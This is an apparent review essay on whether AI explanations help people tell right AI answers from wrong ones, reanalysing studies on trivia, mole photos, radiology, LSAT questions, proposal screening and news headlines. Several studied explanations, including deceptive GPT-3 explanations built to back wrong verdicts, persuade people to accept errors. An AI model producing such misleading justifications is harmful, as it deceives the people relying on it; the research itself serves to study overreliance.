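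The best-supported change is the rise in correct acceptance, which was about 14 points with the one-sided explanation and 15 with the trace. Both increases just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance if we treat every judgment as independent, but the judgments are not really independent because each person made eight of them. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. I take the experiment as moderate evidence that explanations made people accept more right answers, and almost no evidence about how they affected acceptance of wrong ones.

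*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner case of persuasion without information, though the judges were AI models. Fourteen models that handle images and text judged answers to questions about pictures, such as charts and medical scans. Adding a short justification to the answer raised the average acceptance rate from 57.6 to 70.3 percent for wrong answers and from 76.7 to 87.4 percent for correct ones. Bias moved toward acceptance by 0.39 on average, while d′ hardly changed. Generic text that looked like an explanation didn't have this effect, so the models were responding to the specific support for the answer. These results don't establish how people behave, but they fit Palod and colleagues' verdict.

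In Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. People who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′, which measures how well people distinguish sets with the theme from sets without it, differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about this kind of task discriminated better, but their knowledge made no difference to their bias.

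However, the signal in that experiment was a theme among the words, not a right answer from the AI, so its d′ measures skill at the puzzle. The unaided group was also very reluctant to say a theme was present (c ≈ 1.2). The recommendations moved people toward the neutral point, which could be an improvement.

Other experiments don't clearly show whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed 16 explanation conditions from earlier experiments and found no clear overall pattern in d′. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone.

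### Which explanations people found helpful

After each judgment, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0 percent of the one-sided explanations, 72.4 percent of the arguments for and against, 64.0 percent of the summaries and 56.5 percent of the traces.

People gave the highest rating to the one-sided explanations, which could not have shown them how R1 reached its answer because V3 wrote them afterward from the question and the answer. The trace did come from R1 as it worked on the problem, although Palod and colleagues cite evidence that such traces don't reliably reflect what produced the answer either. A trace is also long and full of reversals, which may be why it helped people less.

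The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how often people found explanations helpful for right and for wrong answers.

| Type of explanation | Rated helpful when the answer was right | Rated helpful when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 84% | 82% |
| Arguments for and against | 76% | 69% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 62% |
| Reasoning trace | 62% | 51% |

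With the one-sided explanation, people's feeling of having understood was strongly related to whether they accepted the answer, but almost unrelated to whether it was right. People accepted 43 of the 51 wrong answers whose traces they rated helpful, and 11 of the 49 whose traces they rated unhelpful. However, they rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

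### When the AI is usually right

Half of the answers in the exam experiment were wrong. Most systems that people use at work are right much more often, so the same acceptance rates have different implications for them. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 950 of them right, and people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Answer only | One-sided explanation |
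|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 574 | 703 |
| Right answers rejected | 376 | 247 |
| Wrong answers caught | 23 | 21 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27 | 29 |
| Judgments that were correct | 60% | 72% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 4.5% | 4.0% |

With the explanation, overall accuracy rises by about 13 points, even though people catch 42 percent of the errors instead of 46 percent. Because 95 percent of the answers are right, accuracy depends almost entirely on how people treat right answers. The share of accepted answers that are wrong also falls, since people accept so many more right ones, and only the false acceptance rate gets worse.

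The ranking of the explanations also depends on how often the AI is right. When half the answers were wrong, the trace and the arguments for and against tied for the highest accuracy, at 60.4 percent. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, people would score 74 percent with the trace and 67 percent with the arguments for and against, although they would catch more errors with the arguments. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 95 percent but catch no errors.

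Whether the one-sided explanation would be worth having depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. It would prevent 129 needless rejections and let through about two more errors. If a rejection means that a colleague spends five minutes redoing a sum, and an error means a slightly wrong invoice, that is probably a good trade. It is a bad one if a missed error costs more than about 70 times as much as a needless rejection, as it easily could in a hospital. (The two extra errors come from the difference in false acceptance that could be chance, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

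Berger and colleagues show that a tendency to accept the AI's advice raises accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. In one dataset, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87 percent of the time and unaided people 51 percent, so people would have done better by following its advice more often. But accuracy counts all mistakes as equally bad, and a person whose job is to catch errors may have good reason to treat some as worse than others.

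Explanations can make judges much worse at rejecting wrong answers even when average accuracy barely changes. In Cai and colleagues' experiment with AI judges, explanations lowered average accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers that the models rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. One model, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate with explanations even though it rejected fewer wrong answers.

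People's acceptance rates would probably change as errors became rarer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling items missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. The study did not test AI answers, but if people miss wrong answers in the same way, they would catch even fewer of them than the table suggests.

### Design choices that change the results

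People's ability to check the answer probably matters most. Palod and colleagues chose problems that were too hard for most participants, because someone who can solve a problem doesn't need the explanation. When participants said they knew the solution immediately, they judged 80.0 percent of answers correctly with no explanation and 63.6 percent with a trace. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they did better with a trace, judging 58.9 percent correctly, compared with 46.7 percent for the answer alone. These groups are small, so the exact figures are unreliable.

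An explanation can also help by giving the reader something to check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants had the evidence as well as the AI's explanation, and some reported spotting errors when the two didn't match. Results from unsolvable exam problems therefore apply better to a patient reading a chatbot's answer in a waiting room than to a lawyer who can open the case the chatbot cites.

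Choosing the AI's error rate involves a trade-off between realism and precision. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong, partly because false trust would be rare with a nearly perfect system and every kind of explanation would look fine. At that rate, an experimenter needs 200 judgments to get 100 of wrong answers. If the AI were wrong 5 percent of the time, the experimenter would need 2,000.

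Small numbers also make d′ hard to calculate. Someone who accepts all four wrong answers has a false acceptance rate of 100 percent, and z(100%) is infinite. Researchers often avoid this by adding half a count to the extreme cell, as in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, an experiment on perception. They can also pool everyone's judgments, as in the table of exam results, but pooling understates discrimination if people differ in bias. Suppose two people each have a d′ of 1. One accepts 98 percent of the right answers and 84 percent of the wrong ones, and the other accepts 16 percent and 2 percent. Their pooled d′ is about 0.3.

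Incentives mainly affect bias. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that people can adjust their cutoff to suit the rewards and penalties. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgment, so accepting a wrong answer cost exactly as much as rejecting a right one. A nurse who checks drug doses faces very different stakes, so the bias people showed in the experiment is weak evidence of how readily she would accept an answer. Payment can also affect discrimination if it makes people read more carefully.

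People don't always read explanations carefully. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment with an attention test hidden inside an explanation, which 87 percent of the participants who saw it failed. The researchers later judged that they had hidden the test too well. The AI had also agreed with each participant's first choice on that question, which gave people little reason to study the explanation. Still, if participants skip an explanation, an experiment can reveal little about the effect of reading it.

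Some wrong answers are much easier to catch than others, depending on where they come from. The wrong answers in the exam experiment were R1's own mistakes, but other experimenters write wrong answers or ask a model to invent them. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measured the difference this makes when a language model does the checking. The model's d′ was 5.08 for answers that belonged to a different question, 3.07 for clearly wrong answers on the right topic, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and only 1.78 for its own mistakes. People may not show the same differences, but an experimenter who plants obvious errors should expect people to score higher than they would on a model's own mistakes.

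Finally, some experimenters ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. This shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind, but as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, it can't measure reliance when the person and the AI already agree. In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.4, much like the one-sided explanation in the exam experiment, but a c of about +0.6, which is a strong tendency to reject the AI's answer. People can look stubborn if they answer first and gullible if they see the AI's answer first, even if both groups are equally good at telling when it is wrong.

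## Experiments on whether explanations lead people to accept wrong answers

The exam experiment involved too few judgments to show whether explanations make people accept more wrong answers. In most of the larger experiments, which used trivia questions, skin photographs or competition entries, people who saw explanations followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong. Explanations seem to have helped in two experiments from 2026, one with radiologists and one with questions from a law-school admission test.

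Researchers had often defended explanations by citing experiments in which people made better decisions when the AI explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that explanations had helped only where the AI alone was more accurate than people were with or without its help. In that situation, as with the fake hotel reviews, even an empty explanation will raise people's scores if it gets them to agree with the AI more often. A fairer test needs an AI about as accurate as the people it advises, because then they can't improve their scores just by agreeing.

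Bansal and colleagues tested this on three datasets. People helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, which is possible because people and software tend to make different mistakes. Explanations didn't add to this gain, but they made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. The experiments predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how people respond to fluent text that a language model writes on request.

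### The same push for right and wrong answers

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such explanations on 308 American adults. The participants answered two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (the true share is about 48 percent). Before answering, they read a response from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Theta's answer was wrong half the time, and it came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Each participant answered eight questions, one for each combination of these three factors.

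The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. The table shows how often people submitted the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

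Without sources, the explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by only 4.6 points, which could be chance with about 300 judgments in each cell. The evidence is better when the rows with and without sources are combined: explanations raised agreement with right answers by about 9 points and with wrong answers by about 7 points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 2 to 11). Discrimination stayed near zero, so people were no better at telling when Theta was wrong. Sources on their own lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points.

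People also rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Adding an explanation raised the average from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so the ratings were practically useless for telling the two apart. An explanation also reduced the share of people who said they would ask a follow-up question, from 65 to 28 percent when the answer was wrong and by a similar amount when it was right. This fits well with Trout's idea that the feeling of understanding works as a stopping rule, since most people who were given bad reasons didn't plan to ask for better ones.

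Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Theta's response to the question about Brazil began with "yes" and then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People could notice that the first number is about half the second without knowing anything about South America. They agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent, or even when there was no explanation.

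The experiment's main weakness is that Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly, so that participants would have a reason to consult Theta. The wrong answer was therefore usually the one people would have guessed anyway, which is why they agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. On ordinary questions, people's own hunches would protect them more. The experiment is better evidence about the effect of adding explanations than about how often people accept wrong answers in general.

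Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern among the 623 lay people who judged moles with an AI that was right on ten of twelve photographs. Some participants saw only the verdict and the classifier's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that contributed to the verdict, a set of similar photographs with the same label, or the bullet points from GPT-4V. On average, people judged 69.7 percent of the photographs correctly without AI and 75.8 percent with it. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each format.

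| What came with the verdict | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanation formats rank in the same order in every column. The formats that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong, as one would expect if the explanations mainly affected how readily people followed the AI's verdict.

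Written explanations gave the best results overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with people who saw only the AI's verdict, people who also saw a written explanation did 4.8 points better on photographs the AI got right and 6.5 points worse on those it got wrong. If people responded in the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would be better than the verdict alone only if the AI's accuracy were above about 58 percent. In an interview with Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, similarly attributes the lay people's improvement to their reliance on a model that happened to be very good.

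The extra harm from written explanations is less certain than it looks in the table. In a statistical model that controlled for age, gender and other traits, people lost 4.8 more points with written explanations than with the bare verdict when the AI was wrong, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy when they compared the four formats directly.

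Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people stopped making. The AI's help raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points. Half of the photographs showed melanomas and the overall gain was 6.1 points, so accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point. People therefore improved mostly on the less serious mistake, since calling a harmless mole cancer leads to an unnecessary appointment, while missing a melanoma can be fatal.

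The task for lay participants was also artificial. They had to choose between "melanoma" and "nevus" from a photograph, whereas someone worried about a mole mainly has to decide whether to see a doctor. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made the explanations sound especially confident.

The figures above come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the article on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. In the interview with Columbia DBMI about the article, Xu says written explanations led to a gain of about 13 percent and a loss of about 21 percent, which matches the preprint.

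### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and concluded that the physicians resisted the AI's mistakes. Their task was harder than the lay people's. They looked at 12 photographs of various skin conditions and typed their three most likely diagnoses for each. The AI's suggestion was right about 79 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation came with the suggestion.

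But without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time. If they did about as well on the photographs that the AI got wrong, copying every wrong suggestion would have lowered their accuracy on those photographs by only 11.5 points. The lay people started at about 70 percent, so their accuracy could drop much more. The physicians also made few judgments after wrong suggestions. About 38 physicians saw each format, and each received two or three wrong suggestions. This makes about 95 judgments per format, of which perhaps 11 would have been right without the AI.

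Accuracy also misses most of the deference that could have happened. Suppose a doctor sees a photograph of a Lyme disease rash and types "ringworm", then changes her answer to eczema because the AI suggests it. She has accepted a wrong answer from the AI, but her accuracy on that photograph stays at zero. Testing whether the physicians resisted the AI's wrong diagnoses would require counting how often they replaced their own diagnoses with them, which should be possible using the diagnoses they typed.

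Xu and colleagues also gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. A larger share of students than physicians were what the researchers call "deferential", meaning right only when the AI was right.

But the label "deferential" is misleading for a task this hard. Someone with an 11.5 percent chance of naming a condition correctly will get two photographs in a row wrong 78 percent of the time, and three in a row 69 percent of the time. So about three quarters of such physicians would meet the second half of the definition even if they had ignored the AI on those photographs. Among lay people choosing between two labels with 70 percent accuracy, about 9 percent would. If the medical students knew less about skin than the physicians, more of them would count as deferential for that reason alone.

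The same problem affects another finding in the study, that deferential people had done worse before they saw any AI advice. Among lay people, they had scored 65.8 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for everyone else. The people who most need help may be the easiest to mislead, but people who know less are also more likely to get the two crucial photographs wrong anyway, so some of this gap would appear even if nobody deferred.

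Order seems to have mattered for physicians as well. Half of them gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the other half saw the suggestion first. Seeing it first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19.0 points when a written explanation came with it, the largest increase for any format. Because the researchers assigned the order at random, the flaw in the label should affect both halves about equally. But dividing 153 physicians among four formats and two orders leaves about 19 in each group, so 19 points is a difference of three or four physicians. That is weak evidence on its own, though it is a reason to run a larger experiment. By the second round of decisions, when both halves had seen the same information, their accuracy did not differ significantly.

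Written explanations raised the physicians' accuracy least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the suggestion alone. Zewe reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". That is true of the averages, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 21 points worse with the explanation to 4 points better. But physicians' confidence followed their accuracy more closely with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). For lay people, written explanations weakened the match between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

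Wrong advice did not lower the physicians' accuracy, but the experiment could hardly have shown a drop. Their greater experience may still have protected them. The comparison with the students suggests this but doesn't establish it.

### Rejecting proposals that experts would have kept

Many workplace decisions can't be checked the way a biopsy can check a diagnosis of melanoma. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) describe a field experiment on one such decision at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-impact projects. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage proposals and made 3,002 decisions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners, and the proposals were entries in a 2024 competition on health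 equity.

One group of evaluators worked without AI, a second saw a language model's recommendation for each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19 percent more likely to decide in line with its recommendation, especially when the recommendation was to reject. Adding rationales increased compliance further but did not improve decisions. Lane and colleagues also found signs that rationales led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

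A newer version of the paper, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, is more critical of rationales. It reports that rationales led evaluators to disproportionately follow recommendations to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives", which are proposals that evaluators rejected but an independent panel of experts thought should advance. It attributes this increase to a loss of "productive overrides", in which an evaluator notices that a recommendation is mistaken and goes against it. According to the paper, these were lost because evaluators relied on the persuasive text instead of checking the proposals themselves.

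Wrong rejections are especially worrying at the screening stage. If a weak proposal gets through, judges in the next round can still reject it, but usually nobody looks again at a proposal that screeners have rejected. An organisation could therefore lose good proposals for years without finding out.

In the conference paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but in the newer version, as Wright quotes it, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Whether evaluators with rationales did better than those without any AI therefore seems to depend on the analysis. In both versions, rationales increased compliance without improving decisions more than the recommendation alone did, so that conclusion is safer.

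The standard for correctness is also weaker than in the other experiments. A rejection counts as "mistaken" if the expert panel disagreed with it, and experts can be wrong about which early-stage projects will succeed. The rationales moved evaluators away from the panel's judgment on some proposals, but the experiment can't show how many of those proposals would have succeeded.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes a large experiment in which written explanations made people rely somewhat more on AI predictions but did not substantially change the accuracy of their decisions overall, however persuasive the researchers made the text.

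### Radiologists with better explanations and better advice

The best-known result in favour of explanations is a rise in accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a large one. In the study, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans, typing the diagnosis in their own words. A control group had no AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

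One case was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in her liver. The correct diagnosis was uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The step-by-step text linked the long blindness to the masses in the eye and liver, and ended with the diagnosis of a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first, implying that the mass in the eye might have spread from elsewhere, and omitted melanoma.

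Radiologists shown GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown its short answer. But GPT-4 itself gave more correct diagnoses when it reasoned step by step.

| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
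| Followed right diagnoses with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed right diagnoses with an incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed wrong diagnoses with an incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

(For the list, the percentages refer to the diagnosis at the top.)

In a set of 20 cases, the difference between 75 and 80 percent is one case. If radiologists follow about 90 percent of correct diagnoses, one more correct diagnosis from GPT-4 could add up to 4.5 points to their average accuracy. That is more than half of the 7.2-point advantage over the short answer, and the rest could be chance.

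Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still beat the short answer. When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant advantage for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0 percent with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6 percent with the short answer and 95.8 percent with the list. They note that the second check removes the cases where AI advice made the most difference. It also leaves little room for improvement, since the scores are close to 100 percent.

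Radiologists followed 30.4 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent when it gave a short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors, but the table shows no sign of this compared with the short answer. The reasoning did make radiologists more likely to follow a right diagnosis whose explanation was incorrect, which improved their accuracy but isn't evidence that they checked the explanation.

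When the AI gave a list of diagnoses, radiologists followed 80 percent of the wrong diagnoses at the top of the list if the explanation was also incorrect, and 63 percent if the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes people feel that it covers every possibility, so they stop considering other diagnoses. In the exam experiment, arguments for and against an answer seemed to help people, so whether alternatives help or hurt apparently depends on how the text presents them. Radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, although they accepted wrong answers far more often with the list.

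Another limitation is that the short answers, which averaged 63 words, often included some reasoning. For the woman with the painful eye, the short answer cited the masses in her liver and the disease in her spine as signs of cancer that had spread. So the experiment mostly compares short explanations with longer ones, and we can't learn much from it about the effect of having an explanation at all.

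The results still favour AI advice with reasoning, since the radiologists who received it made better diagnoses. A hospital that gets both better advice and a readable explanation by asking for step-by-step reasoning has no practical need to know which of them improved the diagnoses, unless it wants to rely on radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes. It would then need to know because the radiologists missed about three in ten of those mistakes with either format. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists lost more accuracy by overriding good advice than they gained by catching bad advice.

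### Arguments in words and puzzles in pictures

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents the clearest case of an explanation helping people catch errors. The researchers gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. A typical question presents a short argument and asks which option would weaken it. ChatGPT-5 supplied an answer to each question, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of its answers were right and four were wrong.

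The students were in four groups of 20. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other three groups also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5, an explanation by a human expert, or the probability that ChatGPT-5 gave each option. "Recovery" in the table means that a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
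|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanation, students did better both on questions the AI got right and on questions it got wrong. A general readiness to agree can't explain this, because it would have made them worse when the AI was wrong. They were also more accurate than the AI, which would have scored 60 percent alone. Bansal and colleagues had hoped that a person and an AI together would do better than either alone. This experiment can't confirm that the students and ChatGPT-5 did, because no group answered the LSAT questions without AI.

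Recovery is a stricter measure than rejecting the AI's wrong answer, because the student must also choose the right one. The explanation may therefore have helped partly by teaching students how to work through the question, which would be a useful skill but a different one from spotting a wrong answer.

The experiment is small. Each group made 80 judgments of wrong answers, so the gain in recovery comes to about 16 judgments. If we treat the judgments as independent, the confidence interval for the gain runs from about 5 to 35 points. Cohen and colleagues report that recovery differed significantly between the four groups, but they give the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one is probably a copying error. Even with the explanation, students left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

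In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues report experiments with visual puzzles, in which explanations did not help. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver has to pick the panel that completes the pattern. In one experiment, 100 students in five groups worked on ten puzzles, and the AI's answer was again right on six. Unaided students solved 24.6 percent, and the groups with AI solved between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, with no significant differences between those groups. Recovery was lowest with written explanations, at 16.2 percent, and highest with probabilities, at 37.5 percent. The differences in recovery fell just short of statistical significance.

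Another experiment with these puzzles separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle three times, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 each time: first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation, either written or a heat map.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
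| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw its explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7 percent both before and after they saw the explanation. The rise in confidence and the sample are both small, but the result is what we would expect if explanations increased people's sense of understanding without changing their tested understanding.

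Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations may work better when they are in the same form as the problem. An LSAT question is already in words, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the argument on the page. But a reader has to turn a sentence about shapes rotating across a row into a mental picture before using it. The explanations also came from different models. ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the LSAT questions, while an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote those for the puzzles. Better writing or reasoning by the newer model could account for much of the difference in results.

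### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they use different baselines. The gains of 12.2 points for radiologists and 13.4 points for lay people looking at moles are relative to having no AI, so they include the value of the AI's answer. This table shows changes in percentage points, comparing explanations with the AI's answer alone where the figures allow. For radiologists, the baseline is the short answer.

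| Task | AI's accuracy | Change in right answers accepted | Change in wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, without sources | 50% | +11.0 | −4.6 |
| Moles, lay people | 83% | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Scans, correct explanation for right answers | 75–80% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| LSAT questions | 60% | +26.7 | +20.0 |

Acceptance of right answers rose in every row, though barely among the radiologists. Only the LSAT students caught clearly more errors, and their result is more impressive because they also had to find the right answer for an error to count as caught. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the headlines suggest. The radiology experiment favours explanations when judged by diagnoses, but it does not support the idea that explanations helped radiologists notice more mistakes than a short answer would have.

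Expertise is the most obvious remaining difference between the experiments and probably matters, but it doesn't fully explain the results. The students who did well on the LSAT questions were studying science and engineering and had no stated training in law or logic. The radiologists were well trained and still followed most of the wrong diagnoses that appeared at the top of a list. Expertise seems to help when the format leaves people free to use it.

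Readers' ability to check the answer using the material in front of them fits the results better. Everything needed to judge an LSAT answer is on the page. In the trivia experiment, people without sources could check an explanation only for consistency, and they rejected it more often when it contradicted itself. A written rationale for rejecting a health project gives an evaluator very little to verify, since nobody yet knows whether the project would work.

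This account has to allow for the effort of checking, because explanations didn't help with the visual puzzles, even though those were also fully on the screen. It also isn't enough for a question to be in words. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues, who had found no benefit from explanations. Students given those explanations were 17 points less accurate than students given ChatGPT-5's. An explanation has to direct readers to a check that they can do and that would give a different result if the answer were wrong. Readers can check GPT-4V's bullet point about the lopsided mole, but harmless moles can be lopsided too, so the result could be the same even if the answer were wrong.

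## What in an explanation produces confidence it has not earned

People often become more confident after reading an explanation, even when it gives them no useful way to check the answer. Of the causes researchers have proposed, the best supported are the mere presence of reasons and confident wording, because experimenters varied each directly and measured how people responded. The evidence for length is somewhat weaker. Explanations rated highly for quality have turned out not to be very useful, but the judges in those experiments were language models. There is only indirect evidence that explanations mislead people by misreporting how the system reached its answer. Some researchers have suggested, without testing it, that training on human preferences makes explanations too convincing.

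### Reasons for a wrong verdict

The simplest way to find out whether reasons persuade people is to compare how they respond to a wrong verdict with and without reasons. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues made this comparison with 589 American adults in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict on each, and could then revise the rating. Some people saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". Others saw the label followed by "because" and an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Many of the verdicts were wrong, and the explanations supported those verdicts too.

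This table shows how wrong verdicts changed people's ratings, in points on the five-point scale.

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when an explanation came with it | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The label had the larger effect, but the explanation increased that effect by more than 40 percent for both kinds of headline.

The paper's title refers to a different comparison, in which false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the difference may simply reflect the limits of the rating scale. If someone rates a true headline at 3.8 on a scale of 1 to 5, an honest explanation can raise that rating by at most 1.2 points, while a false one can lower it by up to 2.8.

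After a false explanation, people who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more than other people did. However, they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation may have made them feel more knowledgeable.

Reasons can persuade people even about common sense, where they hardly need help. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of answers to everyday questions, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. It argued against "bedroom", the right answer to the radio question, by saying that many people share theirs.

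An argument can make an unlikely answer easier to imagine without adding any evidence about the situation. A dropped glass will probably break, but one can argue that it might bounce by imagining a rubber mat on the floor. The reader learns nothing about the actual floor, but can now picture a case in which the glass would bounce.

The table gives average ratings for questions about social situations and for general knowledge questions. The gap is the difference in average rating between right and wrong answers.

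| Argument shown | Social: right | Social: wrong | Gap | General: right | General: wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers. Arguments in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point and lowered the ratings of right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it seem open to doubt.

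The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters, so the difference in raters may explain some of the change. People may also avoid the ends of the scale when they have more to read. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, though, because arguments against wrong answers lowered ratings that were already low.

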